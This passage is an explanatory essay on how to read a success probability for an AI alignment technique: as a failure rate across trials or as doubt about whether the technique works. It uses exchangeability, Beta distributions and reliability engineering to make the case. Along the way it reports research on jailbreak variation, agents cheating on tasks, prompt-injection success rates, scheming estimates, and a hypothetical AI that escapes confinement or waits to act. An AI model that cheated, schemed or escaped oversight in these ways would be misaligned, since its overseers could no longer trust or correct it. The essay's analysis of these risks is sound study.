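# What a success probability for an alignment technique means: a failure rate, or uncertainty about whether it works

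## Two claims behind one number

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines AI alignment roughly as the work of making AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. An alignment technique is a training or design method that serves this aim. For instance, developers might train a model on examples of refusing dangerous requests, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. No known technique is certain to work, so people often attach a probability to one. A statement such as "This technique works with probability 90%" can be true in two quite different situations.

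Suppose a developer uses the technique to train 100 models, varying only the random choices in training. In one case, about 90 of the models turn out aligned and about 10 misaligned. In the other, all 100 turn out the same way, because the technique either works for this kind of system or has a flaw that makes every model misaligned. Nobody knows which, but after weighing the arguments, the developer is 90% confident that the technique works.

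In the world with the mixed batch, 90% is a frequency, the fraction of many trials in which the technique succeeds. In the all-or-nothing world, it is a credence, our degree of belief that the technique works at all for a given system. These are the frequency and epistemic readings of the sentence.

A developer who will train only one model, with no chance to test it, can ignore the difference, since the model has a 90% chance of being aligned either way. The difference matters if the developer trains a second model after the first turns out misaligned. In the mixed world, the second still has about a 90% chance of being aligned. It and every later model will be misaligned in the all-or-nothing world, because the failure is systematic, meaning that it has a cause all the trials share.

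### Where chance enters

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves, and many alignment techniques are applied at this stage. A recipe is everything the developers choose for training, including the data, method and settings. A training run carries out the recipe once and produces one trained model.

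Two runs of the same recipe can produce different models, because training typically starts from random weights and takes its data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In the experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which further trained an existing model, the seed set the data order and the starting values of some small matrices that the method adds to the model. The data, settings and number of training steps stayed the same. The researchers had been ranking recipes by one score each, which assumes that a second run of a recipe would return the same score. When they first tested this assumption, they found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice as large as the variance behind the error bars that papers usually quote.

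Even models trained from the same seed can differ in which jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its safeguards) work on them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained one model twice more from its original seed and compared which jailbreaks worked on each copy. The copies were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models from different seeds were. The two new copies had the same seed, code and type of hardware, so small irregularities in how graphics processors compute were enough to make them differ.

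Chance also plays a part when people use the finished model. The model writes one piece of text at a time and normally draws each piece at random from weighted options, so it can refuse a prompt and then comply with the same prompt a minute later. Each answer produced this way is a sampled response. Chang and colleagues collected 20 sampled responses from each model for each prompt and used the share of non-refusals to measure how vulnerable the model was to that prompt.

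### Aleatory and epistemic

Engineers who calculate the reliability of structures call these two kinds of uncertainty aleatory and epistemic. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the person modelling the problem sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if they see none. The scatter in the mixed batch of models is aleatory for a developer who cannot predict what a seed will do, while the doubt in the all-or-nothing world is epistemic. Because both definitions depend on what the modeller can foresee, the same uncertainty could change category as tools improve, which is one reason to ask how fundamental the distinction is.

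In practice, the two usually occur together. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past data, so those statistics are uncertain too. Similarly, a developer may be fairly sure that an alignment technique fails in some fraction of training runs but unsure whether that fraction is 2% or 30%.

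A single frequency has no room for that second doubt. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that risk scientists often turn to subjective probabilities for this reason, and suggests that an evaluator might put the chance of inaccurate information from a model at between 25% and 50%, where a bare "40%" would hide the lack of knowledge. The all-or-nothing world is the extreme case, in which the only candidates for the failure rate are 0% and 100%. (One formula covers this case, the mixed batch and everything between them.)

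*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) classes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI as epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. The paper points to the shortage of historical data and the limited help so far from research into models' inner workings. This doesn't show that any particular technique either always works or never works, but it makes it unwise to assume that a stated 90% came from counting successes and failures.

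### A rate of what?

A frequency also needs a denominator. "It fails 10% of the time" is incomplete until the speaker specifies what counts as one trial, and for an alignment technique there are at least four candidates.

| One trial is | What changes between trials | What a 90% success rate means |
|---|---|---|
| a response | the prompt and the random draw of text | nine answers in ten are acceptable |
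| a training run | the seed and other accidents of training | nine trained models in ten are aligned |
| a recipe | the data, method or settings around the technique | the technique succeeds in nine recipes out of ten |
| a period of use | the situations that the system meets | nine months in ten pass without a failure |

A technique can be random at one of these levels and all-or-nothing at another. Suppose one technique leaves every model with a 10% chance of giving a bad answer to any prompt. Its responses vary randomly, but practically every training run fails if success means producing a model that gives no bad answer in a thousand. Now suppose another technique produces a flawless model in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth a model that gives only bad answers. Across all the models' answers, the failure rate is again 10%, but anyone using a single model sees a rate of either 0%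 or 100%.

Real models fall between such extremes, and the experiment by Chang and colleagues was large enough to separate three of the levels. They took 25 data recipes for pretraining, three pretraining seeds for each, and two post-training seeds for each resulting model, which made 150 models, all of them small. Then they asked whether the jailbreaks that broke one model also broke another, using a correlation that would be 1 for perfect agreement. Models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the post-training seed agreed almost completely, at 0.984. A different pretraining seed lowered the figure to 0.811. A different data recipe on top of that lowered it only a little more, to 0.779. (These last two figures are still high, partly because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and give way to the strongest attacks.)

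So which jailbreaks break a model depends mostly on its pretraining run. But for how often jailbreaks break it, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The data recipe's share is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

Whether a weakness counts as "systematic" therefore depends on which stage of training the developer can repeat. The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. A weakness to a particular attack is close to systematic for a developer who can repeat only the safety training, but largely a matter of chance for one who can repeat all of pretraining.

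The verdict can also depend on how success is defined. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an alignment step that adjusted the style of a model's answers and was repeated with three seeds. A measure of stereotyped output rose in every run, by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. If success means no increase, the step failed all three times, and the side effect looks systematic. If the developer tolerates an increase of up to one percentage point, success depends on the seed. Three runs are too few for a stable estimate of the spread, as the study notes, but they show that a side effect can consistently go in the same direction while varying in size.

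The same ambiguity affects risk over time, because two systems that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in their first month can carry very different risks after that. In the first case, training gave the system either good aims or bad ones, and it acts on them at once. Nearly all the danger then lies in the first month, and a system that behaves well through it will probably go on behaving well, unless its bad aims include waiting for a better moment. In the second case, the system's aims are fine, but a rare situation that could arise on any day would lead it to cause a disaster. Each month then brings a fresh 1% risk, which adds up to roughly 70% over ten years.

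### Three published numbers

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One column gives the share of runs in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, cheated to complete ordinary work. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This figure is a frequency. A "run" here is one attempt at a task by a finished model, not a training run, so each trial is close to the level of a single response.

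Retellings can easily misstate what counts as a trial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of *scenarios*, which cannot be right, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. The slip matters because an average can hide how cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of 4% fits both an agent that cheats in one run out of 25 whatever the task and an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. Anyone about to deploy the agent on work resembling that one scenario would need a breakdown by scenario to tell which it is. The rates are also subject to ordinary sampling error. The test repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

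The same Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two figures could both be correct, because the rate depends on the tasks.

Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, use another kind of trial, a series of 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded in 94.3% of these trials against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That figure could come from an agent that gives way to each attack independently about 17% of the time, or from one that gives way to the first attack in 94.3% of test cases and never gives way in the rest.

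Any such count also leaves out failures that nobody notices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, and it treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The count also leaves out other models that the same recipe could have produced. Each row of the tracker describes one released model, so it cannot show whether a model from a second training run would have cheated as rarely.

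Joe Carlsmith's estimate for scheming is instead a degree of belief. An AI is scheming, in his sense, if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put his "subjective probability" of this at about 25%. The estimate assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans, and that its developers trained it with the standard methods of the time on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says in a footnote that the number comes from his gut, with no quantitative model behind it. In an earlier report on the computing power of the brain, he also asked readers to treat his probabilities as "credences", not as claims about objective frequencies.

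Calling the 25% a credence doesn't settle how often such models would scheme. It is about *a* model that meets the conditions, so it fits a world in which one such model in four schemes as well as a world in which either all of them do or none. Some of Carlsmith's arguments support the all-or-none case because they concern features that every such training run would share, above all the claim that a very wide variety of goals would give a model a reason to scheme. But he also allows that training may be path-dependent, meaning that chance events during training can lead runs of the same recipe to different models. A run that happened on a schemer-like goal early might then keep it, even if training overall favoured something else. The more weight one gives to that possibility, the more reasonable it is to read his 25% as a rate.

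Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). This figure can't be a frequency in any ordinary sense, because the event can happen only once and there are no similar decades to count. It also isn't about an alignment technique. The Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger also called the risk from present models low and said the worry is superintelligence arising from self-improving AI.

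His figure therefore combines his views on whether such a system will arrive within ten years, whether developers' techniques will work on it, and what will happen if they don't. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone would answer 10%. So would someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. These two people disagree about alignment, and subtracting 10% from 100% doesn't give either one's estimate of how likely a technique is to work.

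Anyone acting on such a number needs to know which reading is meant, because the reading affects the answers to three questions. If developers train or deploy a system many times, does the chance that something goes wrong rise with each trial or stay the same? After a failure, is a second attempt with a new seed worth making, or will it reproduce the flaw? How much should a hundred good trials raise our confidence if they might never reveal the flaw we fear?

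## The probability model that contains both readings

Let q be a technique's true success rate, the fraction of trials in which it would succeed if developers could repeat the trial indefinitely. In the world with the mixed batch of models, q is 0.9. In the all-or-nothing world, q is either 1 or 0, and the developer doesn't know which. A developer could also be unsure whether q is 0.8 or 0.95, or think only that it is probably high. A belief distribution over q covers all these cases by assigning a credence to each possible value of q, with the credences adding up to 1.

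Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have long used two layers of probability like this. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) start with the chance that a component fails when the plant needs it, which they treat as the fraction that would fail in a large population of equivalent components. Analysts don't know this fraction because operating data are sparse, so they describe their uncertainty about it with a second distribution. In Li's terms, this uncertainty is the outer layer of the model, and the randomness in whether a component fails is the inner layer.

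### From one trial to many

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a technique always works (q = 1) and that it works in 80% of training runs (q = 0.8). The chance that one run succeeds is the average of the two rates, 0.9. To find the chance of ten successes in a row, the developer has to calculate it for each rate and then average the results. Ten successes are certain if q = 1 and have a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, if q = 0.8, so the average is about 0.554. If the developer knew that the rate was 0.9, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349.

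The general formulas follow the same steps. Write E[...] for an average over the belief distribution, with each value of q weighted by its credence, and call the average rate p. At any given q the trials are independent, so n successes in a row have probability qⁿ and n failures in a row have probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaging over q gives:

- P(success in one trial) = E[q] = p
- P(n successes in n trials) = E[qⁿ]
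- P(n failures in n trials) = E[(1 − q)ⁿ]

Under the pure frequency reading, q is certain to equal p, so the last two formulas become pⁿ and (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrink with every extra trial. Under the pure epistemic reading, q is 1 with credence p and 0 with credence 1 − p. The chance that every trial succeeds is then p and the chance that every trial fails is 1 − p, however many trials there are. Both readings give p as the chance that a single trial succeeds.

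Every other belief distribution with the same average gives a result between these two. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies to functions whose graphs curve upwards. A straight line between two points on such a graph lies above the graph, so the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. For two or more trials, qⁿ curves upwards between 0 and 1, so E[qⁿ] is at least pⁿ, and the two are equal only if there is no doubt about q. The same argument applies to (1 − q)ⁿ, so doubt about the rate also makes an unbroken run of failures more likely. The upper limit holds because multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by itself can't make it bigger, so qⁿ never exceeds q and E[qⁿ] never exceeds p.

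For two trials, the gap is the variance of q, a standard measure of how widely the belief spreads around its average, because E[q²] equals p² plus that variance. For the developer who hesitates between 1 and 0.8, the variance is 0.01, so the chance of two successes is 0.82, compared with 0.81 for a known rate of 0.9. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p), its largest possible value, gives the between-trial correlation, which here is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. This correlation is 0 in the frequency reading and 1 in the epistemic reading.

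### When one unknown rate makes sense

These formulas assume that all the trials share one rate and are independent given that rate. This assumption about training follows from a weaker judgement about order, called exchangeability. A sequence of trials is exchangeable if rearranging the outcomes never changes their probability. For instance, a success followed by two failures has to be as probable as two failures followed by a success. Independent trials with a known rate are exchangeable, and so are many sequences in which early outcomes carry information about later ones.

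In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone regards an endless sequence of successes and failures as exchangeable, their probabilities are exactly those of a person who has a belief distribution over an unknown rate q and treats the trials as independent at each value of q. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, loosely describes such a sequence as a "mixture" of independent sequences.

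Kirsch's proof also shows how to recover the belief distribution. It raises the fraction of successes in the first N trials to the power k. Multiplied out, this is the share of all ways to pick k trials from the N, repeats allowed, in which every picked trial succeeded. When N is very large, hardly any picks contain a repeat, and exchangeability makes all the rest equally likely to consist only of successes. As N grows, the expected share therefore approaches the chance that the first k trials all succeed, which is E[qᵏ]. Knowing this chance for every k determines the whole distribution. So a developer who can state the chance of an unbroken run of successes of every length has already committed to a belief distribution over q, even if they have never thought about a hidden rate.

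The rate in the theorem is the long-run fraction of successes, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) notes. No random process needs to have picked it. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) illustrates this with an urn of unknown composition. The mix of balls is already fixed, and exchangeability describes only the information of the person drawing them, who judges that the order of the draws is uninformative. A technique's success rate can likewise be fixed but unknown.

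Exchangeability is easy to defend for training runs of a single recipe, because seeds are arbitrary labels and nobody has a reason before training to expect seed 17 to do better than seed 18. It is much harder to defend for a series of increasingly capable models. A technique might work on the early ones and fail on the later ones, in which case their order would matter. *Six Statistical Senses* stresses the value of finding the right variable to condition on. Here that could mean grouping the models by capability and treating only those within a group as exchangeable, with a separate q for each group.

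The theorem also requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Suppose a colleague plants a flaw in exactly one of two models and doesn't say which. Swapping the models doesn't change the probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable, but a flaw in one guarantees that the other is sound. No belief distribution over a shared rate q can produce this pattern, because uncertainty about q can only make the outcomes more likely to match.

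### Between the extremes

Few people's beliefs about a technique will match either reading exactly. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent beliefs in between. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and gives each value of q a weight proportional to qᵃ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵇ⁻¹. Its average is a/(a + b) and the correlation between trials is 1/(a + b + 1), so a developer can choose the average and the correlation separately. Large values of a and b concentrate the belief in a narrow peak, close to the frequency reading, while values near 0 concentrate it near q = 0 and q = 1, close to the epistemic reading.

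An average of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.25 require a = 2.7 and b = 0.3. Someone with these beliefs gives about 36% credence to a success rate above 99%, about 30% to a rate below 90%, and about 3% to a rate below 50%. The chance that ten trials all succeed is 2.7/3 × 3.7/4 × 4.7/5 × … × 11.7/12, where each factor is the chance that a trial succeeds if all earlier ones did. The chance that all ten fail is 0.3/3 × 1.3/4 × 2.3/5 × … × 9.3/12.

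| Between-trial correlation | Belief about q | All ten trials succeed | All ten trials fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frequency reading) | all on 0.9 | 0.349 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.25 | Beta with a = 2.7, b = 0.3 | 0.609 | about 0.001 |
| 1 (epistemic reading) | 90% on 1, 10% on 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The chance that everything fails is by far the more sensitive of the two results. It differs by a factor of a billion between the pure readings, and a correlation of 0.25 is enough to raise it ten-million-fold. Anyone who quotes a figure like one in ten billion for ten failures is therefore claiming to know the success rate more precisely than almost any evidence about alignment could support.

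Even together, the average and the correlation don't determine the chance of a long run of failures. A developer who gives 69% credence to a technique that never fails and 31% to one that works in 67.5% of trials should put the chance of ten straight failures at about 4 in a million. A developer who gives a credence of 1 in 37 to a technique that never works, and the rest to one that works in 92.5% of trials, should put it at 2.7%. Both have an average of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.25, so they agree about any single trial and any pair of trials. Their chances of ten straight failures differ more than 6,000-fold because they place different amounts of credence at or near q = 0.

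The same effect appears in research on language models that try the same problem many times. A common measure in this research is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it as 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where p is the model's success rate on one problem and E averages over problems of different difficulty. The term E[(1 − p)ᵏ] is the formula for n failures with different letters.

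On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each new attempt. The average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, because the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures. This slower decline can follow a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts multiplies the remaining failures by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a power law close to zero. (Strictly, the theorem concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.) *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also derives a power law by assuming a Beta distribution over failure rates, and its curves fit the results of several language models well.

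The same arithmetic applies whether the spread is measured across a set of problems, as in these studies, or describes one person's doubt, as in a belief distribution. With the Beta distribution in the table, the probability of unbroken success also declines as a power law. The chance of 100 successes in a row is about 32%, compared with about 3 in 100,000 if the success rate were known to be 0.9.

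### One mistake, opposite errors

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a technique works at all, and someone else mistakes this for a 10% failure rate. If ten models trained with the technique are deployed and one bad model is enough to cause a disaster, the real risk is 10%, but the mistaken calculation gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the developer instead needs just one good model out of the ten, the risk of having none is still 10%, but the mistaken calculation gives one in ten billion. The misreading therefore overstates the risk when one failure is enough to cause a disaster and understates it when one success is enough to prevent one, while mistaking a true failure rate for doubt does the opposite.

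(One success is enough only if someone can recognise it. *More Bang for the Buck* starts its analysis by assuming a perfect verifier, which always knows whether an attempt has succeeded. Nobody has such a verifier for alignment.)

If a technique has a 90% chance of success, the expected number of failures in 100 training runs is ten on either reading, so calculating it doesn't reveal the mistake. The readings differ in the spread around that number. The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is 3 failures if the runs are independent, about 15 if the correlation between any two runs is 0.25, and 30 if the runs all succeed or fail together. Someone whose losses are proportional to the number of failures can ignore the spread. It matters a great deal to someone who can cope with 20 failures but not with 100.

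Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this the more important reason to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Doubt about a shared quantity makes otherwise independent random events dependent, and analysts who misclassify it may overlook the dependence. The paper illustrates the problem with two simple examples, one about systems and one about reliability over time.

Nuclear engineers face this problem when they estimate the risk that backup equipment will fail. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two identical pumps both fail, and engineers think the pumps' shared failure rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. The chance of losing both is 2%, the average of 0% and 4% (20% squared). Squaring the average rate of 10% would give only 1%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this effect the "state-of-knowledge correlation" in its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments.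 Engineers often estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so an error in one estimate is repeated in the others. The NRC warns that ignoring this underestimates both the average risk and the uncertainty around it.

The remedy is simple in a simulation: in each round, the computer draws one value for the uncertain failure rate and uses it for every component in the group, instead of drawing a new value for each. The NRC also tells engineers not to confuse this correlation with common-cause failure, in which a single event or defect disables several components at once. Engineers' beliefs about the failure rates of different pumps can be correlated even when the pumps are physically independent, so a risk model should include both effects.

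Unwin and colleagues tested how much the classification matters, using a model of welds in reactor pipes that crack under stress over 60 years. An outer loop drew values for the quantities in doubt, and an inner loop simulated random variation for each draw. They then changed which inputs counted as doubt and which as randomness. From this limited test, they concluded that such a reclassification is likely, in general, to change the findings a decision-maker would rely on. One of the outputs pooled all the simulated results, on the premise that the decision-maker doesn't care where the uncertainty comes from. That premise is harmless for a single trial, since only p matters.

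### Risk over months and across copies

In an online debate, AI safety researchers discussed an imaginary AI system called SketchyBot. Running one copy for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world. The researcher who proposed the example had earlier reasoned that running it for five years would almost certainly be fatal. The chance of surviving 60 months is 0.95⁶⁰, or slightly under 5%, but only if each month brings a new 5% risk, independent of the months before.

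The 5% could instead express doubt about whether SketchyBot is completely safe or will destroy everything on its first day. For someone with a 5% credence in the second possibility, the cumulative risk is 5% on the first day and still 5% after 60 months. A Beta distribution with a correlation of 0.25 again falls in between. It represents the view of someone who thinks each month carries the same risk but is very unsure how large that risk is.

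| Time in use | New 5% risk each month | Beta, correlation 0.25 | Lucky or unlucky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 months | 46% | 23% | 5% |
| 60 months | 95% | 38.5% | 5% |

One commenter objected that the risk need not compound even if it comes from pure chance. Suppose a random event settles SketchyBot's values when someone first switches it on, with a 5% chance that they turn out bad. All the danger then lies in the first month, as it did for the system that training had given either good or bad aims. The total risk stays at 5%, as in the case of the two worlds, because a random event that happens once, before the first trial, gives the same probabilities as uncertainty shared by all the trials. Whether the months are independent therefore matters more here than whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic.

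Similar reasoning applies to copies. A thousand copies of one trained model have the same weights, so if the danger lies in values that training has already settled, the thousand copies carry the same 5% risk as one. If the danger comes from rare situations that a copy might meet in use, each copy adds exposure, and 60 copies running for one month are as risky as one copy running for 60 months. Bier and Lin (2013) point out in *On the Treatment of Uncertainty and Variability in Making Decisions About Risk* that doubt about an industrial technology makes the risks at different facilities, or to different people, dependent on one another. They argue that this can matter both for judging whether one technology is safe enough and for comparing it with others.

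Suppose developers train 20 versions of SketchyBot separately, and each run has an independent 5% chance of producing bad values. The chance that at least one version is dangerous is about 64%. If the 5% is instead doubt about whether the design all 20 share is safe, that chance remains 5%. Developers can distinguish these two cases by training another version, but not by copying one model or using it for months.

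Doubt about which of these models applies can raise the estimate. Suppose someone is 80% confident that SketchyBot's values are settled once, at the start, and gives 20% credence to a new 5% risk every month, which compounds to about 95% over 60 months. The total risk over that period is then 0.8 × 5% plus 0.2 × 95%, or about 23%, more than four times the 5% risk from the first model alone. The same commenter raised this possibility, adding that some worlds might contain an AI that decides each morning whether to destroy the world.

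SketchyBot also takes the compounding model seriously. On this view, the advanced AI systems that developers are likely to build might not be dangerous by default, but could have a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous every second they run, for example by breaking out of confinement or reaching some critical insight about the world. Compounding is correct for a known, constant hazard. A risk of 5% a month is about 2 in 100 million each second, and it compounds to about 95% over five years.

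Another participant in the debate thought it better to estimate directly the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous during its working life, because people have much better intuitions about that than about a probability per second. The reply was that the rate still matters for decisions. Developers might want to run a risky system for only a short time, and if most of the danger lies far in the future, they have time to prepare for it. Both positions are reasonable, and the total and the rate can be used to check each other. Someone who accepts a constant hazard of 5% a month but rejects 95% over five years should revise one of the two numbers or drop the assumption that the hazard is constant.

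In the case of the two worlds, surviving a single day would prove that we live in the lucky one, because the unlucky one would already have ended. Real evidence is weaker. The same researcher warned that the absence of visible danger is not strong evidence that an advanced AI system is safe, because the system may be waiting for a better moment to act. If it is waiting, its months in use would not be exchangeable, because the months without visible danger would come first. A constant 5% a month would overstate the early risk and understate the later risk.

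## Objections to the distinction

The calculations so far distinguish a success rate from doubt about that rate, but not everyone accepts this distinction. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that engineers have used probabilities to judge the safety of structures for more than 50 years and still debate what the probabilities mean. Li adds that engineers often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations, even though the theory for separating them is well developed. A critic could go further and argue, on any of four grounds, that the two kinds are really the same.

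### If training is deterministic, where is the chance?

A computer program with fixed inputs gives a fixed output. Once developers have chosen the data, settings and seed, a training run can therefore end in only one way, and the chance that it produces an aligned model is either 0 or 1. Someone who claims that a technique succeeds in 90% of runs is then just describing their ignorance of which seeds produce aligned models. If so, the frequency reading is really the same as the epistemic reading.

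One could dispute the critic's facts, since the copies that Chang and colleagues trained from a single seed still differed. But the critic can answer that the hardware irregularities behind this difference also had causes. Unwin and colleagues concede the general point, calling the idea of irreducible uncertainty outside quantum physics "more one of practicality than of principle". Their weld model is deterministic, and all its uncertainty comes from inputs that the analysts can't specify exactly.

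A better reply is to accept determinism, because a frequency over seeds needs only variation that the developers don't control and can't foresee. If training is deterministic, there is a list of a million seeds with a fixed outcome for each. If nine-tenths of those outcomes are "aligned" and the developers pick seeds without seeing the list, they will succeed about nine times in ten. In the all-or-nothing world, every outcome on the list is the same, which is also compatible with determinism.

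The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a 1997 review of a method for assessing earthquake hazards, takes a similar view. It attributes most of the uncertainty in such assessments to ignorance about the state of the earth's crust. Even so, with a very long record, one could count how often earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 strike in a 50-year period. Without other relevant information, it would be reasonable to use that frequency for the next 50 years.

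The panel added that near-term events depend heavily on the present condition of the crust near the site, which a long-run frequency leaves out. Similarly, a developer who notices something odd halfway through a training run has a reason to depart from the general rate for that run.

Determinism affects what counts as a new trial. If training were perfectly deterministic, repeating a seed would reproduce the same model, so a new trial would require a different seed.

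### One decision, one number

Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy a model, and its alignment technique has a 90% chance of success. A rational chooser weighs each possible outcome by how likely they think it is, and the chance of success in one trial is the same on both readings. The company makes only one choice, so it seems able to use the 90% without considering which reading applies.

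The National Academies panel illustrated this reasoning with a bet on a coin. The uncertainty is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic once the coin has landed but nobody has looked. The amount of uncertainty is the same, so a rational person should accept the same odds at both times. The panel also pointed out that analysts can calculate the average hazard at a site without labelling each source of uncertainty, as long as they include them all.

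This is right for a single bet. But suppose a bookmaker takes ten bets on heads. If all ten are on one coin that has already landed under a cup, the bookmaker will have to pay everyone or no one. If each is on a different coin, the bookmaker will probably pay about five people. Every bettor faces the same odds in both cases, but the bookmaker needs to hold more cash in the first. Similarly, the risk to a developer who deploys ten models depends on whether they would fail together or independently.

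The critic might reply that deploying ten models is still one decision, which requires only a credence. That's true, but the credence must now be in a different proposition, such as "at least one of these ten models is misaligned". The 90% success probability for each model doesn't determine that credence, so the distinction matters again whenever a decision covers several systems, attempts or periods.

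The panel found a further limit, which can apply even to a single building. It cited Veneziano (1995), which showed that the present average is enough if the estimate will stay the same throughout the project's life. If new research might change the estimate, the decision should allow for that, because a rise above the regulatory limit can force the owner to strengthen the building at great expense, while a fall saves only a little.

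An alignment technique could create the same problem. If a company knows that the technique fails in 10% of training runs, it can plan for those failures from the start. If it has a 10% doubt about whether the technique works at all, it may learn next year that every product it has built needs replacing. On the panel's account, the decision depends on how much of the uncertainty later knowledge might remove, which can be small even when little is known now.

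### Counting over recipes

Every frequency depends on a class of trials to count over, often called a reference class, and no fact about the world determines which class to use. Developers might count over training runs of one recipe, or over all the recipes they might have written, treating the one they have as a draw from that set. Suppose each recipe either always works or never works, and nine in ten of the recipes that a team like theirs would write do work. The 90% is then a frequency across recipes, even though no single recipe works only some of the time.

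*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) took this step for safety software. One case behind the paper was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was flawless, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was simple and hard-wired, so engineers might have been able to argue that it had no design faults.

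Littlewood and Rushby call a system like this backup "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it is used. A given system is either perfect or not, so it is unclear what a 1% probability of imperfection could be a frequency of.

Their answer is to treat the program as a random selection from the set of all programs. The problem it has to solve, and the way the team develops and checks software, determine how likely each program is to be selected. The probability of imperfection is the proportion of such selections that would produce a program that isn't perfect for the task. They admit that this frequency is "a little harder" to make sense of than an ordinary failure rate.

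In this construction, a team would have to develop the program again from the beginning to get a second draw. Using the first program a thousand times is still only one draw. Likewise, if the thing drawn is an alignment recipe, training another model with a new seed doesn't count as another draw. The critic is right that the developer can call the 90% a frequency, but it is a frequency over recipes. The runs of any one recipe still succeed or fail together, so the calculations for repeated runs don't change.

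Nor does the construction remove the doubt. Nobody can list the programs that a team might have written, so Littlewood and Rushby need a second step, in which assessors state their beliefs about the true probability of imperfection. Assessors also set aside some probability for faults that both systems share, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor requires. (The first step pays off when the two systems work together, because it gives a simple upper limit on the risk that both fail.)

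The distinction can also be hard to apply in practice. Littlewood and Rushby note that we may know a development method improves software on average and still know almost nothing about what it did for a particular system. Similarly, a developer could learn that nine in ten alignment recipes work and have good reasons to think that theirs is unusual. The choice of reference class then matters a great deal, and the developer has to defend it by arguing how similar the recipes are.

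### A line that moves with the model

Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance can depend on the analyst's model. One objection is that if several models are equally legitimate, the division is arbitrary and nobody should base a decision on it.

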